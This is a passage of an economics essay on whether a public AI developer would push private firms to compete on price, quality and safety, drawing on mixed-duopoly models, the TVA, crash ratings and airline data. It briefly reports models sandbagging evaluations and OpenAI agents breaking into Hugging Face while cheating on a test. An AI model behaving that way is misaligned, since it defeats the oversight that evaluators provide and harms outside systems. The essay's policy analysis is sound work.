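The same equations show how the pressure on a leading private firm depends on the distance between the two products. Let r be the public product's quality divided by the private one's. Under price competition, the private firm's best quality s and price p are

s = 4(4 − 3r + 2r²) / (4 − r)³ and p = 2s(1 − r) / (4 − r).

Putting different values of r into these formulas gives the following.

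| Public quality as a share of private quality | Private firm's quality | Private firm's price |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.251 | 0.116 |
| 25% | 0.256 | 0.102 |
| 50% | 0.280 | 0.080 |

A public competitor with 10% of the private firm's quality lowers that firm's price by about 7% and leaves its quality practically unchanged. At 50%, the firm's price falls by 36% and its quality rises by 12%.

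Quality in the model means what buyers would pay for, so these percentages do not translate into test scores. An AI model with half the frontier's score on a programming test might be worthless to a software company but adequate for sorting letters. The gap that matters to buyers therefore varies by task. Apertus is far behind the frontier overall, but it would be a serious rival to a company selling Romansh translation.

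The formulas also leave out other competitors, but the leading AI companies already compete with each other and with free open-weight models. A customer thinking of leaving compares a company's offer with the best alternative, so a public model that is worse than the free ones adds very little pressure. To change private prices or performance across the general market, a public developer would have to be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight models, or offer something else that customers will pay for, such as a guarantee about where their data goes.

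### Which tier to enter and who pays

A public firm does not always raise its rival's quality, even when the two compete on price. Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, study markets where higher quality makes every unit more expensive to provide, as extra nurses do in a care home. In their model, everyone buys, and the public firm chooses its price and quality to maximise welfare. It sets its price so that the difference between the two firms' prices equals the difference in their unit costs. People then choose the better product only if the improvement is worth its cost to them.

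In one of their examples, buyers' valuations of quality are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make. Two private firms would choose qualities of 9.75 and 11.25, because more similar products would force them into a price war. If one of the firms is public, the qualities are 10.25 and 10.75, which is the best result for society. If the public firm takes the lower tier, it causes the private firm to reduce its quality, and buyers are better off because they no longer pay for more quality than they want.

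This ideal result depends on how buyers' valuations are distributed. With most distributions, the two qualities are either both too high or both too low. There is also more than one equilibrium, an outcome in which neither firm wants to change its choice, and the firm with the better product may be public or private depending on the equilibrium. Laine and Ma see both patterns in the United States, where the best universities in the Northeast are private, while public nursing homes are on average better than private ones. A public firm may do more good in the upper tier or the lower one, depending on the distribution, so a government would need to know a lot about an AI market's customers before choosing a tier.

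A public provider's effect on a private rival's quality also depends on funding. Klumpp and Su (2018), in *Price-Quality Competition in a Mixed Duopoly*, consider a public provider that offers a basic product to poorer people while a private firm sells a premium one to richer people. Suppose the government orders the public provider to cut its price. If the government pays for the cut, the basic product becomes more attractive to everyone, and the private firm raises its quality to keep its customers. If the government doesn't pay, the public provider has to lower its quality. The private firm's customers care more about quality than price, so they find the public product less tempting than before, and the private firm can lower its own quality without losing them.

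Klumpp and Su's results depend on certain assumptions about preferences and incomes, but the logic applies easily to AI. A free public chatbot would put pressure on paid services only if its budget also paid to keep the underlying model good. If legislators stopped funding new versions, private companies would face less pressure.

A public firm may also change how much its rivals spend on research. Poyago-Theotoky describes a model of a winner-take-all patent race in which nobody can copy the result. Private firms spend too much there, and a public competitor leads every firm to spend less, which raises welfare. Where copying is easy, firms tend to spend too little, and a public firm can make up some of the shortfall. AI developers copy each other's methods quickly but also race for customers and investment, so neither case clearly describes them.

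### When a welfare-maximising firm does harm

De Fraja and Delbono showed in 1989 that a public firm can reduce welfare by trying to maximise it. The first example in this section uses their model. In it, public ownership of one firm raises welfare from 3,125 to 3,200 when that firm has one private rival, but lowers it slightly, from about 3,889 to about 3,878, when it has three.

The harm comes from how the firms divide production. Each extra unit costs a firm more to make than the last, so a given amount is cheapest to produce when every firm makes an equal share. The public firm makes twice as much as each private one, and its last unit costs twice as much as theirs. This waste is worth accepting when there are few private firms and prices are far above cost. When there are many private firms, competition already keeps prices down, so the public firm has less to correct.

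The public firm's presence reduces total welfare slightly, and the loss falls entirely on the companies. With three private rivals, buyers gain about 329, while the four firms' combined profits fall by about 340. With these costs, welfare never falls by more than about half of one percent, however many private firms there are. Someone who cares more about AI users than about AI companies' shareholders would still want the public firm.

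The government could also avoid some of the waste by having the firm pursue profit as well as welfare. De Donder summarises work by Matsumura on a market with one private firm and one partly public firm that does this. In that model, giving some weight to profit always improves the result. If the public firm produces slightly less than the amount at which price equals cost, society loses almost nothing, and the private firm makes up the difference at a lower cost per unit. Partial state ownership could have this effect if the state's shares carry enough votes to influence output.

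De Fraja and Delbono compare a public firm with the same firm in private hands, but most supporters of a public AI option want to add a new developer, which would have to pay for its own research and training. According to De Donder, a 1989 study by Cremer, Marchand and Thisse found that taking over an existing firm always produced more welfare than creating a new public one, because a new firm duplicates the fixed costs. At some cost levels, a single public firm eventually drove every private firm out of the market. Duplicated fixed costs are a serious objection in frontier AI, where one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the firms in the 1989 model sell identical products, so it leaves out anything a public developer might do differently.

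### The Tennessee Valley Authority's electricity rates

Electricity is a convenient test of how a public competitor affects prices, because public and private utilities sell much the same product. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and generate electricity. Franklin Roosevelt had said during his 1932 campaign that government power projects would be a "national yardstick" against overcharging.

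The TVA set low rates from the start. Households in towns that bought its power paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 they used each month, and less after that. The average American household was paying about 5.5 cents. Commonwealth & Southern, the holding company that owned the main private utilities in the region, soon cut its own rates and offered further reductions to customers who used more power.

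Because a house normally had only one company's wires running to it, the utilities risked losing whole towns rather than individual customers. Voters could decide to set up a municipal electricity system, often with federal loans, and buy power from the TVA. The TVA first pushed private rates down. Then, in 1939, Commonwealth & Southern sold its Tennessee subsidiary to the TVA and local public distributors for about $78 million, and public power replaced the private company in much of its territory.

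The utilities called the yardstick unfair. The TVA borrowed cheaply because the federal government backed it, and it did not pay the same taxes private companies did. The utilities also objected to how it divided the cost of its dams. A single dam can prevent floods, help barges and generate power. If the TVA assigned half the cost to flood control and navigation, its electricity customers had to repay only the other half, and nobody could prove from accounting rules that half was the right share. Even the TVA's first chairman, Arthur Morgan, publicly questioned whether the comparison was fair. Roosevelt dismissed him in 1938 after a long feud with his fellow directors.

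Supporters replied that the private companies' own costs were inflated and that low rates partly paid for themselves. When households use more electricity, a utility can spread the cost of its lines and power stations over more units. The private companies' customers also used more power when rates fell, which gave the second argument some support.

The subsidy made the TVA's rates a poor measure of what electricity ought to cost, but private companies still faced pressure because they could lose towns to the TVA. It is harder to say how much of the fall in private rates was due to the TVA, because electricity was getting cheaper across the country in the 1930s, including in places far from the Tennessee River.

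A public AI developer would face the same dispute. If it trained its models on a state supercomputer without paying for the time, a regulator could learn little from its prices about what private companies could afford to charge. Publishing the full cost of its computing, staff and electricity would make the comparison fairer. Whether or not it published these costs, it could win customers with subsidised prices.

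### Canada's public and private railways

Public and private firms often have the same costs in the models, but critics of public AI doubt that a government developer could ever be as efficient as a private one. Canada's two national railways allow a rare comparison of public and private efficiency. Canadian National, owned by the federal government, and Canadian Pacific, a private company, ran parallel routes across the country and competed for much of the same freight.

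In *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment* (1980), Caves and Christensen compared the state-owned Canadian National railway with its private rival, Canadian Pacific, from 1956 to 1975. They measured total factor productivity, the amount of transport each railway produced from its combined labour, fuel, equipment and materials. Government help with a railway's debts does not raise this measure. Canadian National was less productive at first but caught up with Canadian Pacific. Caves and Christensen concluded that the inefficiency people often notice in public enterprises comes from a lack of competition rather than from public ownership itself.

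Their study does not measure whether Canadian National made Canadian Pacific cheaper or better. If anything, they describe private competition influencing the public firm. But the study does weaken the claim that a public firm must always be too inefficient to compete, although Canadian National, like Airbus, had years to catch up. Wider comparisons are less clear. De Donder describes the results of research on public and private firms' costs as often ambiguous, and Poyago-Theotoky cites reviews that reach opposite conclusions.

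### What buyers have to know and value

All these models assume that buyers can judge quality. In Laine and Ma's model, customers see both firms' prices and qualities before they choose. Electricity and railway customers can see nearly as much. A household can compare its bill with a neighbouring town's, and a company that ships grain soon learns which railway delivers late. AI users can also check many features for themselves, including price, speed and whether the code a model writes runs. A public developer near the frontier could plausibly push private companies to do better on these features.

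A private firm has little commercial reason to match a public rival's improvement unless its customers can see it and want it enough to pay for it or switch providers. This weakens the pressure to match a rival on most safety testing, which customers cannot see, and on improvements that mainly benefit other people.

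## Why firms compete less readily on safety than on price

When a company cuts its price, customers see the cut before they buy and keep the savings. The company can also raise the price again if the cut was a mistake. Customers can't easily see safety work before they buy, its benefits go partly to other people, and the company can't easily reverse it. It also usually takes longer than a price cut. These differences matter much more for a model that helps a stranger plan a cyberattack than for a chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy, because the shop's customer notices the error and complains.

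### What buyers can find out

Economists classify products by when a buyer learns their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying, and learns whether a wine is good by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example, because the driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

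Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists also use the term "credence goods" for products with qualities that are hard to check even after purchase. Tuna is one example, since shoppers cannot tell by taste whether the fishing boat harmed dolphins. Much of AI safety is similarly hard for customers to check. A customer can use a model every day for a year without learning whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether the company ever tested for that.

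Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment on competition with 936 people, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment fixed minor problems but did nothing for serious ones. In some versions of the game the experimenters paired buyers and sellers at random, and in others buyers compared prices and chose among several sellers. Some versions also had a liability rule, which required sellers to provide a treatment that worked.

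| Version of the game | Average price paid | Serious problems treated inadequately | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, random pairing | 7.08 | 53% | 18% |
| No liability, competing sellers | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| Liability, random pairing | 7.77 | ruled out | 84% |
| Liability, competing sellers | 5.42 | ruled out | 92% |

Without liability, competition lowered the average price by about a quarter. Sellers also cheated more often, but that increase was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that competition did not improve the service. With liability, competition lowered the price by 30% and buyers still got a treatment that worked.

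The experimenters also tried guaranteeing that buyers knew which treatment they had received, though not whether it was the one they needed. This did not help on its own, and the market achieved 16% of the possible gains. Adding competition between sellers raised the figure to 34%, and letting buyers also recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised it to 46%. Information was more useful when buyers could switch sellers, but the gains were always far below those under liability.

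AI customers are probably in a weaker position than these buyers, who at least found out when a treatment had failed. In the versions with random pairing and no liability, buyers traded in the next round 32% of the time after a failure, compared with 57% after a success. AI customers get no such signal about a dangerous capability that somebody else might use. However, about a quarter of the sellers provided adequate treatment in every round of the most permissive version, although they would have earned more by cheating. Some AI companies may likewise do safety work that earns them nothing.

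### Who bears the harm

A buyer pays the whole price of a product but may suffer little of the harm it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. This harms the people depicted rather than the customer. Competition for such customers could even make products less safe, because they prefer models that do not refuse their requests.

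The market promotes safety better when the buyer is also the one harmed. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that build their services on one company's AI model. One example is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for extra safety training.

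In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents lower a business's costs and help it take sales from rivals. But having more competitors also reduces each business's sales, which makes it willing to spend less on safety. The company that supplies the AI model may spend too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to its customers, and it can recover only part of that benefit through its fees.

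Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and studies the smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The results therefore support only the limited claim that businesses will pay to avoid accidents that cost them money. They give no reason to expect the same spending to prevent harm to people outside the transaction.

Liability can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its application to AI as uncertain. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility may be divided among the developer of the model, the business that built an application on it, and the user. Even if the law were clear, a company could not pay out more than it owns. A disaster that cost ten times a developer's total value would leave at least nine-tenths of the harm uncompensated, unless an insurer had agreed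 to cover it.

Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careless developers higher premiums. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harm from coverage, partly because they have too little information to price it.

### Delay and irreversible mistakes

A company can change a price in an afternoon, but it may need weeks to test a model and fix the problems it finds. If a new model would bring in $5 million of extra profit a week, four more weeks of testing would cost $20 million in delayed profit, on top of the testers' pay. The company might also permanently lose customers to a rival that released its model sooner.

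Part of the cost of delay falls only on the company, because its rivals gain the customers it loses. The company therefore has more reason to avoid delay than society does. If every developer had to wait the same four weeks, none would lose customers to a faster competitor. A public developer that waited voluntarily would not protect private companies from this loss.

Companies also learn about prices by trial and error, and they can handle many AI faults the same way. If a chatbot starts giving wrong answers about tax, customers complain and the developer corrects it. Rare disasters give much less warning. Suppose a company skips some tests, and this creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The company would probably look as safe as its more careful competitors for the whole decade while spending less.

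If a catastrophe happens after a company stops safety testing, the company cannot undo it by resuming the tests. A developer also cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Market punishment would come too late for the victims, and investors who had already sold their shares would escape it.

### When safety work pays

A simple formula combines most of these points. A company that cares only about profit will do one more piece of safety work if

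(b × v + l) × H > C.

H is the expected harm that safety work avoids, and C is the cost of the work, including the cost of delay. Buyers would bear a share b of the harm, and they can see a share v of the harm they would bear. The company would have to pay compensation for a share l of the total harm. Society benefits from the work whenever H is greater than C.

Buyers will pay more only for an improvement they can see and that protects them, so the company earns b × v × H from them. It also saves l × H in compensation. To avoid double counting, l should exclude losses already reflected in what buyers are willing to pay.

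As an illustration, suppose that $1 million of safety work would avoid $3 million of expected harm. Buyers bear 10% of the harm and can see half of that, and liability covers 25%. The company's return is

(0.10 × 0.5 + 0.25) × $3 million = $0.90 million.

This is less than the work costs, so the company does not do it, although society would gain $2 million.

Suppose a public developer makes safety fully visible by publishing results from a test that buyers can use to compare all models. The table shows how the outcome depends on liability.

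| Visible to buyers | Covered by liability | Private return | Does the company do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% | $0.90 million | No |
| All | 25% | $1.05 million | Yes |
| Half | None | $0.15 million | No |
| All | None | $0.30 million | No |

Full visibility adds only $0.15 million to the company's return, because buyers bear so little of the harm. That changes the decision here only because the work was already close to paying for itself. If the same work cost $1.5 million, its benefit to society would still exceed its cost, but the company would not do it with or without the public developer. Raising the share of harm covered by liability from 25% to 29% would also change the original decision, even if buyers learned nothing new.

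Comparable results matter much more when buyers bear most of the harm, as they do when a coding assistant deletes their files. If buyers bear 80% of a $3 million harm and can see half of their share, while liability covers another 10% of the harm, the company would spend up to $1.5 million to avoid it. If buyers could see their full share, the company would spend up to $2.7 million. A public developer that publishes comparable results is therefore likely to improve reliability more than protection against misuse.

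The formula leaves out several motives. Managers and staff may care about safety for its own sake, and a company may want to discourage regulation. Some customers also care about harm to strangers. A government agency, for example, could refuse to buy models that lack adequate safeguards. This would have the same effect as increasing b, without requiring the government to develop a model.

### How comparable the public model must be

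Even when a public developer publishes its safety results, buyers can't compare the safety of its models with that of private ones unless the private companies run the same tests or let someone else run them, as happens with crash ratings for cars.

The public model must also be capable enough for the tests to be meaningful. A weak model may pass a test for dangerous cyber skills because it cannot write an attack, not because it has good safeguards. A buyer would learn almost nothing from that result about the safeguards on a leading private model. For such risks, the public model would have to be close enough to the frontier to need safeguards itself. It could be much further behind and still provide a useful comparison on everyday faults, such as inventing a legal citation.

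A government might get some of the same benefit by testing private models instead of building its own. Brundage and colleagues cite examples in which Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These examples do not show that testing bodies can make all the relevant information public, but they weaken the case for a public developer whose only purpose is to produce comparisons.

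### Why good companies may not reveal their results

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to disclose safety results even without a public competitor. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits the argument to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. They showed that a seller that can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything.

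Suppose five companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can prove its score at no cost, and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If no company publishes its score, buyers assume the average, which is 60. The companies with scores of 80 and 100 do better by publishing. Buyers then know that the remaining scores are 60 or less, so they assume 40, and the company with 60 publishes too. Buyers then assume 30, and the company with 40 also publishes. Buyers can now work out that the last company's score is 20, whether it publishes or not.

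This process can stop early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that proving a score costs a company the equivalent of 15 points. The top three companies still publish. The company with a score of 40 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 25, while buyers assume that each of the two silent companies scores 30.

Another outcome is possible if buyers assume that any company that doesn't publish has the worst score. The company with 40 then publishes, because 25 is better than 20. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies sellers with varying disclosure costs, finds that full disclosure fails a common test of stability whenever partial disclosure is also possible. The test is whether some sellers could credibly explain departing from the expected behaviour. The two weakest companies could tell buyers that publishing is not worth the expense. This explanation is credible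 because both would gain if buyers believed them, and none of the better companies would want to join them.

Proving a safety claim about a frontier model is difficult as well as expensive, and even an honest developer cannot yet prove everything it might want to claim. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

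Brundage and colleagues warn that less cautious developers can make safety claims similar to those of more cautious ones at a lower cost. The audits promised under the White House accord could make such claims harder to sustain, but only if buyers can see the findings.

Silence is also hard to interpret because companies have legitimate reasons for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. A company may also have nothing to disclose because it never ran the test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes later research on sellers who may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. If buyers cannot tell an untested model from one that failed, a company can avoid some bad results by not testing.

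Even a complete set of published results may be misleading. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have seen models perform worse in evaluations than in other settings, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A model that underperforms on tests of a dangerous ability may appear safer than it is. The report also cites a study of models trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests.

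### How buyers respond to disclosure

Disclosure also has little effect if buyers ignore it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI* with 330 people who had to identify skin cancers, decide on loans and spot fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgment or use one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

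In one version, nine of the ten systems were bad, but labels gave participants enough information to identify the good one. Participants mostly avoided the bad systems, yet gave only about 58% of their decisions to the good one. On average, they earned around 20% less than they could have. A simpler label, which showed accuracy but not training-data quality, still helped participants choose better systems when bad ones were less common.

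Participants in this experiment lost their own money when they chose badly, so people may respond even less to information about harm to others. In the earlier illustration, a modest lack of response would be enough to stop the company from doing the safety work. If buyers acted on only 80% of the harm they would bear, the company's return would be $0.99 million, less than the $1 million the work costs.

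Erlei and colleagues also review evidence from other markets. When nutrition labels were voluntary, food companies with healthier products tended to provide them, and the others often did not. Restaurants improved their hygiene when the authorities made inspection grades easy to see. Public report cards also changed how healthcare providers behaved, but some responded by being more selective about their patients. An AI developer could similarly train its model to do well on a published test without making it much safer in ordinary use.

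### Whether rivals follow or free-ride

If a public developer made its models safer, private companies might follow its example or spend less on safety themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that people follow others' example. The study analysed the choices of 338 people who played competing technology companies in two-player races.

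In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. The player in front won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything. The maximum chance of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

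Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe choice by the opponent was associated with roughly 80% higher odds of choosing unsafe next. Players were also more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent chose it, even though the unsafe option always paid more in that round.

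This is encouraging for a public developer that hopes to set an example, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. They caution that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. The players also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about companies that can pass the harm on to outsiders.

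Tsoy's model shows how free-riding could work when companies share the results of safety research. Suppose a business wants 100 units of safety training and its AI supplier provides 30. The business pays for the other 70. If the supplier provides 60 instead, the business pays for only 40, and the AI model is no safer. Total safety rises only when the supplier provides more than 100 units. A public developer that gave away safety data could have the same effect on private companies. It would save them money, but it would make their models safer only if it gave them more than they would have bought on their own.

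Total safety never falls in Tsoy's model, but this result depends on the model's assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a general-purpose developer whose AI system a second company adapts. Tsoy notes that a weak minimum standard can reduce safety in that paper's model. This does not happen in Tsoy's model, which includes competition between the businesses using the AI.

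A company may also gain more from safety work when its rivals become safer, because one company's accident can hurt the whole industry. Suppose an accident at either of two companies would lead to restrictions costing each of them $100 million. One company can reduce its chance of causing an accident from 10% to 5%. If its rival has a 50% chance of causing one, the restrictions will be imposed half the time whatever the first company does, so the improvement is worth only $2.5 million. If the rival's chance falls to 10%, the same improvement is worth $4.5 million.

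A careful public developer would produce this benefit only if it took business from careless companies or got them to change. Just entering the market would leave the existing companies as risky as before.

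## When firms have competed on safety: cars, airlines and AI

Companies can compete on safety under some conditions. Carmakers now advertise their crash-test scores, but they began competing on safety in earnest only after outsiders started crash-testing their cars and publishing the results.

### Cars before and after crash ratings

Ford had tried to compete on safety earlier, with little more than its own claims to support it. Its 1956 models came with a safety package called Lifeguard. The standard features were a steering wheel designed to give way under the driver's chest and door latches that were less likely to burst open, while seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Ford drew on crash-injury research at Cornell University. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, made safety a main theme of its advertising, while Chevrolet advertised performance.

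Chevrolet outsold Ford in 1956, the year of Ford's safety campaign, and much of the industry concluded that safety does not sell. The sales figures only weakly support that conclusion. Chevrolet had also been ahead in 1955, before the campaign. The whole American market shrank in 1956, and Ford's output for the model year fell by about 3%, compared with about 8% for Chevrolet. The 1957 figures fit the industry's view better, since Ford played down safety and overtook Chevrolet, but Ford had also brought out a larger, restyled car. Executives who believed, rightly or not, that safety had hurt Ford's sales had a reason not to repeat the campaign. Buyers also had no independent way to check Ford's safety claims, because nobody outside the industry had tested a Ford against a Chevrolet.

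A 1972 law required the federal government to give car buyers comparative information about crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) started its New Car Assessment Program with 1979 models. It buys cars from dealers, drives them into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and publishes the readings from the dummies inside. The legal standard at the time required protection at 30 miles per hour. Because crash energy rises with the square of speed, the program's test involved about 36% more energy than the legal standard.

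Scores rose slowly. Many of the early cars exceeded the injury limits at the higher speed. In 1993 NHTSA replaced its technical readings with stars, which buyers found easier to use, and by the mid-2000s nearly every new model earned four or five in the frontal test. Buyers could then learn very little from the ratings, and the agency made the tests harder from the 2011 model year.

Europe moved faster. Euro NCAP, a programme backed by the British and Swedish governments and by motoring organisations, published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four within months, and Renault's Laguna earned the first five-star rating in 2001. The Rover 100, an ageing small car, got one star, and Rover stopped making it within about a year.

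Cars with better crash-test scores tend to have fewer deaths and serious injuries. In 1994 Charles Kahane of NHTSA studied head-on collisions, in which both drivers face the same road and weather. When the cars weighed the same, the driver of the car with good test results was 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of the one with poor results. In a 2002 Swedish study, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars had about a 30% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with fewer stars or no rating, though minor injuries were just as common. These studies show that the tests reflect real differences in safety, but they do not isolate the effect of publishing the scores, because airbags, seat-belt laws and legal standards were saving lives in the same years.

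In these programmes, the state tested cars and left others to make them. Europe also had state-owned carmakers, which are an awkward precedent for a public AI developer. The Rover 100 was an updated version of the Metro, which British Leyland had launched in 1980 under state ownership. France controlled Renault for half a century after 1945, yet Volvo and Mercedes-Benz, both private, had stronger reputations for safety. The Metro was an old design by 1997, so its score is weak evidence about public ownership in general. But the case does show that a state can own a carmaker for years without giving buyers any way to compare cars on safety.

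Private bodies can also run safety tests. American insurers, who pay for crashes, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier, and just 3 of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested were rated acceptable or better. Manufacturers had built their cars to pass the existing tests, so the institute had to keep changing the tests.

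### Airlines and their profits

Air travel seems better suited to safety competition than AI, because airline customers risk their own lives when they fly. But they know much less than an airline does about its maintenance and training, so an airline short of money could cut spending on both without anyone noticing.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for signs of this in the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled the number of accidents an airline could expect in a year as

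departures × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The x terms describe the airline, including its experience, average flight length and operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. The exponential keeps the accident rate above zero. Each β gives the approximate proportional change in the rate per unit increase in its x, for small changes. Rose used the previous year's margin because crashes reduce profit, so using the same year's margin would make it hard to separate cause from effect.

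Less profitable airlines had more accidents. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying* that a rise of 5 percentage points in an airline's profit margin, for example from 5% to 10%, was followed by about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among smaller carriers. For the smallest airlines, the same rise was associated with about 20% fewer reported incidents, which are hazards that stopped short of serious damage or injury. For the very largest, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they have easier access to finance, closer attention from regulators and better-known safety records. Incident reports are weaker evidence than accidents, since a careful airline may report more incidents.

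A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated relationship between profit and safety, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and most at risk when they were close to their profit targets. Each 10% deviation from an airline's target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The lead researcher, Peter Madsen, doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

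Both studies link safety to financial pressure, but price competition did not make American flying more dangerous overall. After the government stopped controlling fares in 1978, the accident rate kept falling at about its earlier pace. A study that Rose cites found that the established airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million departures in 1979–85 than in 1970–78, and 71% fewer that began with an equipment failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set minimum safety standards and inspected the airlines, so they could compete on fares but could not legally fall below those standards.

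Passengers could not have enforced that level themselves, because accidents are too rare. The average airline in Rose's sample had 0.165 fatal accidents a year, or about one every six years. An otherwise identical airline with a 15% lower risk would have about one every seven years, so passengers could not reliably tell the two apart from ten years of records.

Airlines seldom advertise their safety, partly because a claim to be safer than a rival is hard to prove and a single crash would discredit it. Such a claim also reminds nervous customers that aircraft crash, which may persuade them to drive instead. Airlines do better by treating safety as a shared concern. Since 1976 NASA, which neither regulates airlines nor competes with them, has run a confidential system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes so that others can learn from them.

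### How AI safety frameworks spread, and how they weakened

AI companies began to match one another on safety, at first in their written policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short of what a model's level required. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models on several kinds of risk and barred the release of any that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

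A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. One signatory was Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a public developer that was adopting a norm private companies had started.

Customers had little to do with the spread of these safety policies. The group now called METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had promoted them. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and it co-hosted the Seoul summit. Companies could also copy one another easily, because a framework takes little work to write. The main expense comes only when a model reaches a threshold and the company has to delay it or build stronger safeguards.

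By 2026, delaying a model for safety posed a much more immediate commercial risk to AI companies, and two had accounted for that risk in their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

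A cautious public developer would do little to restore Anthropic's original pledge. Anthropic's condition depends on how close its rivals are, and another developer near the frontier cannot lengthen Anthropic's lead. A rule that made every company wait would remove the reason for the condition. California took a step toward such a rule in 2025 with a law that requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but the companies still write their own frameworks and can revise them.

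### The promises of autumn 2026

Outside evaluation was already common by the summer of 2026, but the companies set the terms. For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A crash tester can learn most of what matters by buying the finished car, but an AI evaluator also needs to see training records, unreleased models and the company's own monitoring, which only the company can provide.

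In September Anthropic committed itself to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman almost immediately promised the same for OpenAI, although the commitment was demanding and no public developer was involved. The Hugging Face attack had drawn wide public attention to the danger, so the companies were probably responding more to a threat to their reputations than to customers' demands.

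On 29 September came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Its six signatories, which included Nvidia and xAI, promised four layers of checks:

- controls to monitor models during training and deployment, including checks that models do not hack into other systems
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
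- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two companies could therefore both follow the accord and produce results that can't be compared.

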